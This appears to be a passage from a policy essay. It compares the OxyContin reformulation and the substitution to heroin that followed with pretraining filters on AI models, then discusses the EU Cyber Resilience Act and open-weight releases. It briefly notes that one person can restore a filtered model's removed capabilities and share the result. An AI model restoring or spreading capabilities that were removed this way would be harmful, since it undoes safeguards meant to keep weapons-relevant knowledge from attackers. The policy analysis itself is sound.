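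The team also checked other explanations. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of prescription painkillers in general did not. The result held when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, and when they accounted for new state prescription-monitoring systems. They estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure is less certain than the difference between states because it assumes the same relationship holds nationwide.

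Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, approached the question through timing. They took monthly national figures and looked for the month in which the trend changed most clearly. For each candidate month $c$, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data from then on:

$$Y_t = \gamma + (1-A_t)(\beta_1 t_c + \beta_2 t_c^2) + A_t(\alpha_1 t_c + \alpha_2 t_c^2) + \varepsilon_t.$$

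Here $Y_t$ is the heroin death rate in month $t$, and $t_c$ is the number of months from $c$. $A_t$ switches between the two curves and is 0 before month $c$ and 1 afterwards. The constant $\gamma$ is the level at which the curves meet, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error term. The team tried every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as $c$. The strongest evidence of a change was in September 2010, the month after Purdue switched pills. The trend in oxycodone prescriptions changed in August. None of the seven other opioids they examined showed a significant downward break at that time, which makes a general crackdown a less likely explanation.

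Evans and colleagues also divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone and heroin each had before the change. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both drugs had been common. In the other three groups, combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids grew more slowly after the change, so the new pill may have saved some lives where heroin was harder to find.

Neither team found an overall reduction in deaths. Evans and colleagues describe each prevented opioid death as replaced by a heroin death, but they only failed to detect a change in the combined trend, so a modest change in either direction remains possible. The shift to heroin is well supported, since two teams found it with different methods. Heroin use was already rising slowly before 2010, which some researchers have raised as an objection, but that earlier rise doesn't explain why the increase became so much steeper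 just after the new pill arrived.

### What the pill suggests about filtered models

The most important question for an AI rule is what people would use instead of a filtered model. Heroin was cheap, widely available and more dangerous than OxyContin, whereas an older unfiltered model may be a poor substitute for a new filtered one. Evidence from the four groups of states suggests that a safeguard works best where substitutes are scarce, which is a reason to adopt a rule before unfiltered models become highly capable.

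Attackers may also respond differently from people with an addiction. Someone dependent on opioids has a strong reason to find another supply that day. An amateur with a vague interest in biological weapons may give up, although a determined group probably won't. The OxyContin results therefore don't imply that every deterred attacker would find a replacement.

In another respect, a model's safeguards are easier to defeat than a pill's. People shared methods online for breaking down the new OxyContin by baking, freezing or soaking it, but Alpert and colleagues note that these probably took too much time for most users, who had to repeat the work for every dose. With a filtered model, one person can restore the missing capabilities and share the result with everyone. A safeguard that takes an hour to defeat can therefore reduce drug abuse considerably but would hardly protect a model.

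Pretraining filters and abuse-deterrent pills also affect legitimate users differently. Most patients swallow the pill whole and get the same pain relief as before. The FDA wanted ordinary opioids to remain available for those who can't, such as hospice patients who need a liquid or a pill they can crush. Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including virologists who would never misuse it. The case for keeping an unrestricted version available under supervision is therefore at least as strong for models as for opioids.

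### Software and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, is a more recent attempt to regulate design, and it has to deal with products that anyone can copy and modify. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but not medical devices or cars, which have their own rules.

Manufacturers must assess security risks and take them into account when they plan, design and develop a product. They may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Its default settings must be secure, and it should offer attackers as few ways in as possible. Manufacturers must also list the software components they use and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. These duties combine elements of process and outcome rules, but the required outcomes are fairly general, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail.

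Most manufacturers can assess their own products. More sensitive products, such as firewalls, generally need an outside assessment, but manufacturers of open-source ones can usually do the assessment themselves if they publish the technical documentation. This makes sense for ordinary software, because outsiders can read the code and look for mistakes. It would work less well for a filtered model, because outsiders can't inspect the training data and documenting the filter in full is risky.

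The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main design duties apply from 11 December 2027, so it is too early to know whether the Act makes software safer.

A three-year delay would give developers time to build filters and plan training runs. A pretraining rule would need some delay, because developers can't filter data that a model has already learned from. But three years is a long time in AI. The Act's design duties apply to a product already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it later, while its reporting duty covers older products too. An AI law could likewise require developers to report serious misuse of models they had already published, even though it would be too late to filter those models' training data.

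The Act mostly doesn't cover software projects that nobody runs as a business, and volunteers who contribute code aren't responsible for the finished product. It has a separate category for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain problems. It doesn't have to meet all of a manufacturer's duties, and regulators can't fine it, whereas they can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

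This division works because there is usually a downstream company that can take responsibility. A manufacturer that builds a foundation's code into a router has to check the code and can repair it. A company that builds on an open-weight model can test the model but can't go back and filter its pretraining data. When an attacker downloads the weights directly, no downstream company is involved.

Software security also protects users, who generally want the updates. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the old version.

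A lighter regime for non-commercial AI developers would therefore have to be narrower than the one for stewards. It could reduce fines and paperwork but not safety requirements, because a charity's model is no safer than a company's with the same abilities. The law would also need to classify companies that publish weights for free and earn money by hosting the same model, as Moonshot does with Kimi. It would be odd to treat such a company as non-commercial just because the download is free.
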